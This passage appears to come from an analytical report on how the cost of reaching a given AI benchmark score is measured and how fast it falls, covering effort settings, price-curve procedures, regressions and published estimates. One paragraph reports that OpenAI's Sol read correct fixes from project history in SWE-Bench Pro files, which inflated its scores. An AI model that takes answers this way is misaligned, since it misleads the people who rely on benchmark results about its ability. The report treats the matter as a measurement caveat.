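These are costs per attempt, which Chen and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy. A model that costs more per attempt can still cost less per correct answer if it succeeds often enough. Moon did adjust for accuracy and found that, with effort left unspecified, a correct AIME answer cost 2.5 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra, 7.7 cents with Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5. A correct answer from Fable cost 2.8 times as much as one from Sonnet, although Fable's tokens cost five times as much.

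Open-weight models may be especially prone to costing more per task despite lower token prices. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that, in an earlier generation of models, open-weight ones used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes made them more expensive per question.

### The same question at different costs

The cost of answering the same question with the same model varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while the ratio for Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded 2.0.

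Much of this variation averages out over a benchmark, but a few expensive calls can still have a large effect. In Moon's test of Fable 5, the median call cost 10.5 cents and the mean was 21.6 cents. One call cost $1.99, 31% of the spending on all 30 problems. The mean is the right figure for a budget, but with so few problems it depends heavily on whether such a call occurs.

Moon also ran Sonnet 5 both with effort set to high and with the setting left out, which Anthropic's documentation says is equivalent. The explicit setting cost 15% more per call, and 8.7 cents per correct answer instead of 7.7. Moon always queued the explicit request first, which may have affected the results. Whatever the cause, a difference of 10% or 15% between two models in a test of this size is weak evidence that one is cheaper.

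### One model, several effort settings

Running one model at different reasoning effort settings gives several points on a graph of score against cost. Sun and colleagues measured the success rates of eight models at different settings. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of two of OpenAI's models.

| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
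| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where the extra effort was unnecessary. Going from low to extra high multiplied Sol's cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, where it rose from 27 cents to $1.24 per task. In the most extreme case among the eight models, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

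More effort reduces the cost-of-pass only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose by a factor of 1.07 between low and extra-high effort, far less than the 2.5-fold rise in cost on the easier tasks. Each success is therefore cheaper at low effort, but some buyers need the higher success rate, and repeated attempts at low effort may never solve the hardest tasks. A cost study should treat each effort setting as a separate data point rather than pick one to represent the model.

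Turning reasoning off can make a task more expensive. In one of the agent comparisons, Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. The added cost of rereading its own record exceeded the savings on reasoning.

A model can also fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. At extra high effort, Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Luck explains at least some of this, because each task ran only once per setting. In a follow-up with four runs per task on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. A buyer therefore can't count on a higher setting to solve everything a lower one did, but the results don't show that extra reasoning makes Sol worse at particular tasks.

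*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, provides better evidence that more effort can lower scores. Going from low to high effort on the same 200 questions lowered a Gemini model's score from 15.5% to 8.0%, a drop that is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The same change raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%.

Some gains from higher effort settings come from finding the answer instead of working it out. The original SWE-Bench Pro files include each project's history, which can contain the correct fix. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59% at both settings. The uncertainty is large with only 44 tasks, but a cost curve based on the original files would overstate the benefit of the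 extra spending.

A benchmark can also be too easy to show differences in ability, even if it can still show differences in cost. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort settings on two programming tasks, and the model got full marks every time.

A buyer who can reliably check results can start at the lowest effort and move to the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate by nearly six percentage points and cut its cost by 17% compared with always using extra high effort, but it raised the cost for four of the eight models. Part of the higher success rate comes from allowing a second attempt.

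### What to log

A cost per task is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. The example below describes Moon's run of Sonnet 5 but omits the effort setting.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and model | 18 July 2026; Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Effort | Not specified; documented default is high |
| Token cap | 64,000 output tokens per call |
| Scaffold | None; one call per attempt, with a fixed prompt |
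| Runs | 30 problems, five attempts each |
| Failures | 13 of 150 attempts, none of them due to the cap |
| Checking | Automatic comparison with the known answers |
| Cost | 7.0 cents per attempt; 7.7 cents per correct answer |

The effort field should record the provider's own label and the default. If a request doesn't specify effort, GPT-5.6 models use medium and Fable 5 uses high. The same label can also mean different things for different models. "High" is the fourth of the five settings that Sun and colleagues tested for GPT-5.6, but the lowest reasoning setting for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

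A call that reaches a 64,000-token output cap costs 64 cents at Sonnet 5's price of $10 per million output tokens. That is about nine times the average in Moon's run, and the call may produce no answer. Some benchmarks cap spending instead. SWE-Bench Pro counts a solved task as a failure if it cost more than $5, which can lower the scores of expensive settings.

The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its record and decides when to stop. It needs a version number too, because adding rounds of review raised the cost of an attempt by 64% in the Terminal-Bench experiment described above.

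Researchers should log every run separately, with its token counts, so they can recalculate the cost when prices change. Moon sorted the results into correct answers, wrong answers, calls that reached the cap without producing an answer, other calls without an answer, and provider failures. The total cost includes wrong and missing answers because the buyer paid for them. Researchers should separately count requests that the provider rejected without charge.

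The time a user spends waiting for a result and checking it can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and assumed that the user did nothing else while the model worked. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, waiting raised the cost at the extra-high setting from $1.24 to $4.62. At the same wage, two minutes spent checking the result would add $1.12.

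## Drawing a price curve at fixed capability

Once every model has a cost per question at each effort setting, a researcher can choose a score and follow the lowest cost of reaching it:

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score.
2. List every model at every effort setting, with its date, score and cost.
3. Discard the entries that score below the threshold.
4. Go through the rest in order of date and keep each one that costs less than all the earlier ones.
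5. Fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of cost against time in years.
6. Report the annual factor, with an interval and the number of points.

Epoch AI used this procedure in a 2025 study of token prices. A straight line fitted the logarithm of the price much better than it fitted the price itself. A straight line in the logarithm describes a price that falls by the same percentage every month, and the line's yearly drop is the log rate.

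The six models below are fictitious, and the threshold is 70%.

| Date | Score | Cost per question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 72% | $0.30 | Keep |
| April 2025 | 68% | $0.05 | Discard: below the threshold |
| July 2025 | 74% | $0.08 | Keep |
| December 2025 | 71% | $0.10 | Discard: not a new low |
| January 2026 | 75% | $0.02 | Keep |
| July 2026 | 70% | $0.004 | Keep |

The cost falls 75-fold in 18 months, which is a natural-log rate of 2.88 a year, or a factor of 17.8 a year. The line through all four points gives a factor of 17.6 a year.

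The two results agree because the invented prices fall smoothly, which real prices often don't. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year according to the fitted line, but only about 27-fold a year between the first price and the last. The line is steeper because the price dropped 46-fold within three months in early 2024.

An ordinary 95% interval for the invented series runs from 12 to 26 a year. It reflects only how far the four points lie from the line and assumes that their scores are right. If the last model's true score is 69%, it falls below the 70% threshold, so the series ends in January 2026 and the rate becomes 15 a year. The lowest current price for reaching 70% changes much more, from 0.4 cents to 2 cents.

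Even 15-fold a year overstates the decline if the researcher kept looking until July 2026 and found nothing cheaper. In that case, the price fell 15-fold over 18 months, or about 6-fold a year. The fitted line leaves out the last six months because they contain no new low.

The procedure also can't show a price rise, because each point has to be lower than the one before. The line would slope downwards even if prices varied at random with no trend. The curve therefore measures how much cheaper a given score has become, but doesn't show whether prices in general are falling.

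### Choices that change the rate

Small changes to the procedure give different rates from the same six models.

| Change | Points | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 17.6 |
| Lower the threshold to 68% | 4 | 12.3 |
| Use only scores from 70% to 74% | 3 | 18.1 |
| Use every model at or above 70%, cheap or not | 5 | 15.1 |
| Record the lowest price every month | 19 | 13.7 |
| Price the first model at a later $0.15 | 4 | 11.6 |

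Raising the capability threshold by one percentage point can change which model sets the price. In early June 2024, according to Epoch AI's data, the cheapest model that scored at least 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $2.19 per million tokens, while the cheapest that scored at least 87% cost $7.50. Benchmark scores are rarely accurate to one point, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at around three points, so it makes sense to draw the curve at several neighbouring thresholds. The rates of price change at these thresholds aren't independent evidence, though, because the same models often set the price at each one. For example, the MMLU series for 86% and 87% have three models in common.

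A score band sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. In an earlier analysis, from 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sorted models into bands by their scores on a harder version of MMLU, such as 30–50%, and followed the record-low prices in each. A band keeps the models similar in quality, but it leaves out better models that cost less. In the invented data, the band from 70% to 74% excludes the model that scored 75% for 2 cents. The band's price stays at 8 cents until July 2026, although a buyer could get a higher-scoring model for a quarter of that price.

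A threshold suits a buyer who needs at least a certain score, but it doesn't account for quality above that score. Epoch AI's price series for models scoring at least 43.9% on MMLU, GPT-3's score, starts at $60 per million tokens and ends at 7 cents, the price of a model that scored 75%. Few companies still sell a model as weak as GPT-3, so the series can't show how cheap one would be today.

Researchers also have to decide whether to use only the models that set a new low price. Those models matter most to a buyer who cares only about score and cost. Including every model above the threshold describes the market more broadly, and Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines that way in both of their studies. They suggest that developers of the models that didn't set a new low had different goals, such as faster answers or abilities that the benchmark doesn't test.

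Each point should have the date its price took effect. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 in September 2022, and Epoch AI entered the lower price as a new observation with its own date. Gundlach and colleagues did the same in their 2026 study, so they had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

Using today's price for an old model usually makes the decline look slower. If the first hypothetical model later dropped to 15 cents, and the researcher used that price for January 2025, the calculated rate of decline would fall from 17.6 to 11.6. Gundlach and colleagues used current prices in their 2025 analysis. They saw an advantage in this because all the models ran on current hardware, so the trend better reflected improvements in the models and the software that runs them. This is a reasonable way to study technical progress, but it doesn't show what buyers paid at the time.

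Recording the lowest price every month gives equal weight to each month, including those in which nothing changed. It also keeps the series from stopping at its last new low. The 19 monthly prices in the example still come from only four models, so an interval that treats them as 19 independent observations would be far too narrow.

### Effort settings and the gaps between them

If a model reaches the threshold at several effort settings, the price curve uses the cheapest one. Epoch AI compared two models on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, at settings that both scored roughly 27%. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high effort in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million at low effort in December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. This is equivalent to about fivefold a year, but two models are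 too few to draw a price curve, and neither was necessarily the cheapest way to score 27% at the time.

Often no tested setting scores close to the threshold. Suppose a model scores 66% at low effort for 2 cents and 78% at medium effort for 6 cents. The cheapest tested way to reach 70% costs 6 cents, but a setting in between might cost less. Since 70% is a third of the way from 66% to 78%, we can estimate its cost by going a third of the way from 2 to 6 cents on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.9 cents.

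METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a score as a curve that depends on spending, and notes that many studies find a roughly straight line when they plot score against the logarithm of cost. That supports the estimate of 2.9 cents, but the provider doesn't offer a setting at that point on the line. A buyer could instead run a random third of the questions at medium effort and the rest at low effort, for an expected score of 70%. The average cost would be 3.3 cents, which is a safer figure.

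The same rule should apply to old and new models. Many older models had only one setting, while newer ones may have five, so a newer model has more chances to score just above the threshold. This finer choice can account for some of the measured decline. Buyers benefit from it, but it doesn't mean the model itself has become more efficient.

Zhu notes that Epoch AI's more recent work also covers different token budgets. A researcher could test these budgets by running the model separately at each one, or by stopping one long run at several points and scoring its output so far. METR warns that the two methods give matching results only if the model works the same way regardless of the budget it expects.

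### Few points and a steep start

Many series have very few points. Epoch AI required at least four, which would rule out the invented series if its last model scored 69%. Even four points can leave the rate very uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56% on GPQA Diamond fell from $6.00 to $2.19, then 48 cents, then 18 cents, in less than eight months. A line through these prices falls about 240-fold a year, with an ordinary 95% interval from about 19-fold to about 3,200-fold. The data cover less than a year, so the annual figure assumes that the decline would have continued at the same pace.

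A line through only two points fits perfectly, so no interval can be calculated. Gundlach and colleagues had this problem when they applied their 2025 method to GPQA Diamond and found only two record-low prices among the models scoring above 70%.

The starting date of a price series can matter as much as the number of points. Epoch AI used each new record score as a threshold, so its series started when a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls fastest right after that first model, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

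If the log rate declines steadily between those two values, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A researcher who measures only the first year would report a 38-fold annual decline, while one who measures both years would report an average of about 19-fold a year for the same score.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology lower the price. The order of releases may also contribute to the drop. The first model to reach a score is often a company's most expensive one, and a smaller version may follow within weeks. If the first invented model had a smaller version that passed the threshold for 10 cents in February 2025, the curve would begin with a threefold drop in a month, even though the company may have developed both models together.

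Rates of price decline at two score thresholds are easiest to compare when both series cover the same length of time since a model first reached each score. The calendar dates should also match, because declines can speed up across the whole market. When Epoch AI dropped all prices from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The rate rose even for scores that models had reached before 2024, where removing the steep early decline should have lowered it.

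### Using every score at once

A threshold discards all the models below it and ignores how far the others exceed it. A regression can use the full range of scores. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time + error

The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one: logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and 70% has a logit of 0.85. Going from 89% to 99% raises the logit about six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. This fits how scores tend to respond to computing power, with each further point harder to gain as a model nears 100%.

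Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so Zhu moves them inwards by a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.1% or 99.9%. A perfect score then has a logit of 6.9. Moving it by a full point would give 4.6 instead, so the choice can affect the result if many models have perfect scores.

Fitting the equation to all six invented models, with natural logarithms and time in years since January 2025, gives these coefficients.

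| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β0 | −3.34 | A score of 50% cost about 3.5 cents in January 2025 |
| β1 | 2.03 | Doubling the odds, for example from 70% to 82%, multiplies the cost by about 4 |
| β2 | −2.35 | The cost of an unchanged score falls 10.5-fold a year |

The rate is lower than 17.6 mainly because the regression includes the December 2025 model, which cost more than a better model already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues exclude a model from their main results if an earlier one scored higher and cost less. Applying that rule here removes only the December model and raises the rate to 13.7. The April 2025 model stays in, even though it missed the 70% threshold, because no earlier model was both better and cheaper.

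The ordinary 95% interval is 0.9 to 120 a year with all six models, which includes a slight rise in cost, and 3.7 to 50 with five. The scores in the example are also too close together to estimate β1 precisely, so a real study needs many more models with a wider spread of scores. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues had 53 points after removing the models that earlier ones had beaten, and their 90% interval was still 2.4 to 11.5 a year.

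The equation assumes that the price of every score falls at the same rate, but Gundlach and colleagues' own results by score band show much faster declines in the highest bands. The equation also gives a price for any score, whether or not a model has reached it. For the invented data, it puts the cost of scoring 90% in July 2026 at 9 cents, although no model has scored above 75%.

### The best score for a fixed budget

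The same list of models can show how much performance a fixed amount of money buys. For each date, the researcher removes every entry that costs more than the budget and takes the highest score among the rest. The table shows the results for the invented models.

| Date | Up to 30 cents | Up to 10 cents | Up to 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 72% | None | None |
| April 2025 | 72% | 68% | None |
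| July 2025 | 74% | 74% | None |
| January 2026 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| July 2026 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The April 2025 model now counts because it was the first that a buyer with 10 cents could afford. The July 2026 model made a score of 70% five times cheaper, but it does not change the table. A buyer with a fixed budget for each question would care only about the April 2025 model, while one who needs a score of 70% and has millions of questions would care only about the July 2026 model.

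METR points out that the cost of a fixed score is finite only for models that can reach it. New models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, so this cost doesn't fully describe progress. It would be enough if each generation only did the same work more cheaply by a constant factor. A fixed-budget comparison can include both models that can reach the score and models that can't.

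A fixed budget works well when scores level off at low spending. If scores keep rising with spending, the ranking of models may depend on the budget. A budget can also be so large that it fails to separate good models. METR cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which success rates were too high for the institute to calculate its measure of ability without a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

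Gundlach and colleagues used both readings. On AIME problems, 10 cents bought about the same score as $1 had three months earlier. They also reversed the regression, predicting the logit of the score from time and log cost. On GPQA Diamond, the logit rose by 0.68 a year at constant cost, enough to take a model from 50% to 66%. When cost was allowed to vary, it rose by 1.30 a year, enough to go from 50% to 79%. Much of the improvement therefore coincided with higher spending.

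Reversing the regression also changes the estimated price decline. The reversed equation has a cost coefficient of 0.57, apparently for each tenfold increase in cost, since only base-ten logarithms make the two sets of published results consistent. Dividing 0.68 by 0.57 gives 1.19 powers of ten, so the cost of reaching a given score would fall about 16-fold a year. The original equation gives 5.3-fold for the same 53 points. The estimates differ because least squares treats the scatter as error in the variable on the left, which is cost in the original equation and score in the reversed one. In practice both variables contain error, so a study that reports only one direction understates how uncertain its rate is.

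## What the published price curves found, and why they disagree

Published estimates of how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper range from 1.7-fold to about 900-fold a year. The studies all track the lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score, or a similar measure. They differ in whether they price tokens or questions, which years they cover, which scores they choose and how many models they include.

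### Price per token

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year. For each month, Appenzeller found the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 reached it for 6 cents, a thousandfold fall. GPT-4 was the first model to score 83%, in March 2023. The price of that score fell 62-fold by November 2024, or about 12-fold a year.

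Appenzeller took a plain average of input and output prices and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so other companies' models may have been slightly cheaper at times. Many of the scores came from the models' developers. Appenzeller also warns that some models may have been trained on the test's questions.

Epoch AI's 2025 study covered six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On each benchmark, the study used the scores of well-known models as thresholds and tracked the lowest price per token among models that matched each score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. Across all the thresholds, the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

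Most of that spread follows a pattern. The table groups the study's 21 price series by the model whose score they match, with rates calculated from the fitted lines in Epoch AI's data.

| Score to match | Series | Length of each series | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 6 | 16–34 months | 9–18 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 16–23 months | 16–76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 11–15 months | 36–250 |
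| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 7–9 months | 180–860 |

The price of matching a model's score fell faster for more recent models. One possible reason is that prices were falling faster everywhere during the later dates that the lower rows cover. Those rows also cover less time, so the steep fall that follows a new record makes up more of each series. The table can't separate these two effects. Epoch AI cautioned that its fastest declines all came in the most recent year and might not last.

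Epoch AI and Appenzeller got similar results when they priced nearly the same level of performance. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% fell 12-fold a year, while Appenzeller found that the price of reaching 42% fell tenfold a year.

The 21 series are also not fully independent, because three models set the final price in 19 of them: Microsoft's Phi 4 in nine, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in six and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four. If one of these models were unusually cheap, or its test score overstated its ability, it would raise many of the estimates at once.

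Phi 4 accounts for most of the 900-fold figure, which is based on the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond. That price started at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and reached $2.19 in September. In December, Phi 4 lowered it to 12 cents, with a score of exactly 53%. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models to lower the price would have been DeepSeek-V3, at 48 cents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 18 cents. A line fitted to the prices without Phi 4 falls about 150-fold a year. The scores have a standard error of around three points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

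### Cost of running the benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by its prices at the time. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They used the regression described in the previous section to estimate how fast the cost falls at a constant score. Their mathematics test was a mock version of the AIME, and their programming test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In the table, "Best-value models" excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

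| Benchmark | Models included | Prices | Annual factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best-value | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 135 | 3.8 | 2.1–6.8 |
| Mock AIME | Best-value | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 |
| Mock AIME | All | 109 | 7.0 | 3.7–13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best-value | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7–32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 21 | 1.6 | 0.4–6.9 |

A factor below 1 means the cost rose. Both intervals for SWE-bench Verified include 1, so the data are consistent with no decline in the cost of programming work, but also with a 32-fold annual decline among the best-value models. The study's headline range of 5-fold to 10-fold therefore rests mainly on results for science questions and competition mathematics.

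The rate of decline also varies widely by score, which the range does not show. When Gundlach and colleagues analyzed bands of GPQA Diamond scores separately, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where the price dropped suddenly.

They give three reasons why their rates are lower than those in Epoch AI's 2025 study. One is that a price per token misses the growth in tokens per question, especially from reasoning models. This is a sound objection to pricing tokens, but it probably explains little about Epoch AI's high rates, because none of the models that set a price in Epoch AI's series was a reasoning model. Ordinary models may also have started to write longer answers, but hardly by enough to account for the difference between a 10-fold and a 100-fold decline. The growth in reasoning could explain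 more about their own lower rates, by slowing the decline in cost per question during 2025.

Another reason they give is that their data start in April 2024 and so leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI's data suggest the opposite, because its median rate of decline, 50-fold a year, rises when prices from before 2024 are excluded. The different periods could still matter if the decline slowed after early 2025, when Epoch AI's data end.

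Their remaining reason is that they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. This is more convincing, because a single model like Phi 4 affects a line through 53 prices much less than a line through four.

How the two studies treat scores probably matters at least as much. Epoch AI estimated a separate rate for each threshold and reported the whole range, while MIT's main analysis uses one rate for all scores. MIT's 31-fold decline in the highest band comes from a procedure much closer to Epoch AI's. It lies well inside Epoch AI's range, but below the median of 50.

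### The cheapest route to a score

Epoch AI studied price trends again in September 2026, in a report by Roodman that also measures the price per question instead of per token. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, across different effort settings and token budgets, and arrived at the 13-fold annual average.

How fast the cost falls depends on the kind of task. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given score falls 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics, but only 7-fold to 10-fold on games of skill such as chess. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an 11.7-fold fall for competition mathematics. Their interval includes the whole range from 16 to 19, so the two studies are compatible on the one subject where they can be compared directly.

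Their overall figures are harder to compare, and the evidence for a real difference between 5-fold and 13-fold is weak. The 13-fold average is just above the MIT interval for GPQA Diamond, but it covers other subjects too. Reversing the MIT regression raises the MIT estimate from 5.3-fold to about 16-fold.

The average also combines very different rates of decline. The price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye describe the later decline as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages (32% against 66%). In log rates, the later decline is only a little over a third as fast (1.54 a year against 4.32).

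The average rate of cost decline across many scores therefore depends on how many of them are new. When records are frequent, more of the scores are new and the average is high, even if the cost of a score of any given age falls at the same pace as before.

Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the 13-fold rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. Appenzeller's thousandfold fall starts in the same month and gives a slightly slower rate, tenfold. Roodman and Bye consider their own numbers reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact, since a benchmark score is an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

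### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye's best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in just under 18 months. Tabarrok (2026), in the economics blog post *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses it to illustrate the trend of a 13-fold fall per year. But the cost in this example fell 725-fold, while the trend would have produced only about a 47-fold fall in that time. The example also depends on the identity of the first model and the date of the last price, both of which are uncertain.

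Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's own list of models dates o3 to 16 April 2025. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, which suggests the example uses o3-mini.

The example's cost of 30 cents fits o3-mini less well. Erol and colleagues found that o3-mini cost about 2 cents per attempt on AIME problems, a fifteenth as much. The model may have run at a much higher effort setting on GPQA Diamond, or the example may combine o3's cost with o3-mini's release date. If o3-mini could score 75% for about 2 cents a question, the decline to 0.04 cents would be about 48-fold, or 13-fold a year, which would make the most dramatic example an ordinary one.

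The last price is for GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis (2026) lists at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at its launch on 9 July 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut, which brought the prices to $0.20 and $1.20, according to Willison.

The example probably uses the lower price. The cut took effect one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, which fits "just under 18 months" better than the launch date does. At the launch price, 0.04 cents would pay for at most about 70 output tokens, with nothing left for the question, compared with about 345 after the cut. An answer to a PhD-level question could fit in 70 tokens if the model did almost no reasoning, but 345 is more plausible. Luna was also unlikely to hold the record at launch, when its output tokens cost four times as much as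 those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

If the example uses the reduced price, the cut accounts for a factor of five, or about a quarter of the total decline on a logarithmic scale. Luna would have cost about 0.2 cents a question on 29 July, a 145-fold decline up to that point. The table shows how the annual rate changes with the two dates, assuming the 30-cent figure is right.

| First model's release | Luna's price | Total decline | Annual factor |
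|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 (o3-mini) | After the cut, 30 July 2026 | 725-fold | 81 |
| 31 January 2025 (o3-mini) | At launch, 9 July 2026 | 145-fold | 32 |
| 16 April 2025 (o3) | After the cut, 30 July 2026 | 725-fold | 166 |
| 16 April 2025 (o3) | At launch, 9 July 2026 | 145-fold | 57 |

The price cut belongs in the curve, because customers did pay less for the same model from that day on. But it shows how much an estimate from two prices can depend on when the researcher stops collecting data. A longer series is less sensitive to the end date. If a three-year series ended with Luna's price after the cut, and its first and last prices gave a 13-fold annual decline, using Luna's launch price instead would reduce the rate to about 7.6-fold.

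Tabarrok concludes from the Epoch AI report that frontier models are rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The example supports only the narrower claim that Luna, the cheapest model in its family, matched a score that a more expensive model had reached a year and a half earlier.

### Coding benchmarks and other measures

Two coding benchmarks suggest faster declines than Epoch AI's average. One of them, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after seeing the results. The cost per task of matching GPT-4's score fell about 430-fold, from about 60 cents in June 2023 to 0.14 cents in summer 2025, or 21-fold a year. A line fitted to the costs of many scores gives a faster decline, with the cost halving about every two months, or falling 65-fold a year.

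The fitted line is steeper partly because each score's series starts when a model first reached that score, which gives the early months a lot of weight. The fit also uses summer 2025 prices for every model, including the old ones. This probably matters little for closed models, which rarely changed price, but an open-weight model may have cost more when it was new.

The choice of regression matters even more. The table shows the annual factors for WeirdML and for Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, under three assumptions about what causes the scatter around the regression line.

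| Where the fit assumes the error lies | WeirdML | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| In the cost | 33 | 31 |
| In both cost and date | 65 | 365 |
| In the date | 146 | about 3,200 |

The same Aider results therefore support a rate of 31-fold or one a hundred times higher. They cover only about a year and lack many of the small, cheap models that could now reach the lower scores. Most of the studies above assume that the error lies in the cost. Under that assumption, the two benchmarks give very similar rates, close to the upper end of the MIT interval for SWE-bench Verified.

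CatalystNeuro, a neuroscience software company, has a more recent estimate based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that this cost fell about 30-fold in the year to August 2026 and finds that the decline is speeding up. That year probably ends just after Luna's price cut, which could explain some of the acceleration. The estimate is still evidence against a sharp slowdown after early 2025, one of the possible explanations for the low MIT rates.

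*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower declines by tracking token prices within market segments instead of the price of reaching a given score. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is a 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold decline per year. These rates apply to a buyer who always chooses from the same segment. They don't account for improvements in the models, and an economy model today can do far more than one from 2023.

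### Where the gaps come from

The three studies that report separate rates for different scores have different averages, but all find that prices fall much faster for newly reached scores than for older ones.

| Study | Newest or highest scores | Oldest or lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 180–860 | 9–18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 31 | 1.7 |
| Roodman and Bye | 75 | 4.7 |

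The columns are only roughly comparable. Roodman and Bye measure the age of a score directly, while Gundlach and colleagues sort by score, which is a rough proxy for age because models generally reached the highest scores last. Epoch AI's older series include the early months, when prices fell steeply, which helps explain why their rates are higher than the other two in that column.

Much of the disagreement between the headline figures therefore comes from which scores each study tracks. A study that concentrates on recent records will report a rate of 30-fold or more, while one that follows old scores for years will report a rate closer to 5-fold or 10-fold. Neither is a better estimate of a single underlying rate. A company that wants to know when today's best performance will become affordable needs the first column's rates for the early months and lower rates after that. A company already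 using a two-year-old level of performance should expect savings closer to those in the second column.

The mix of scores explains only part of the disagreement. Even among new scores, Epoch AI's 2025 rates are several times higher than the others. Each rate comes from four or five prices spanning less than nine months, so a small error in one score or a single cheap release can multiply the annual rate, as Phi 4 did.

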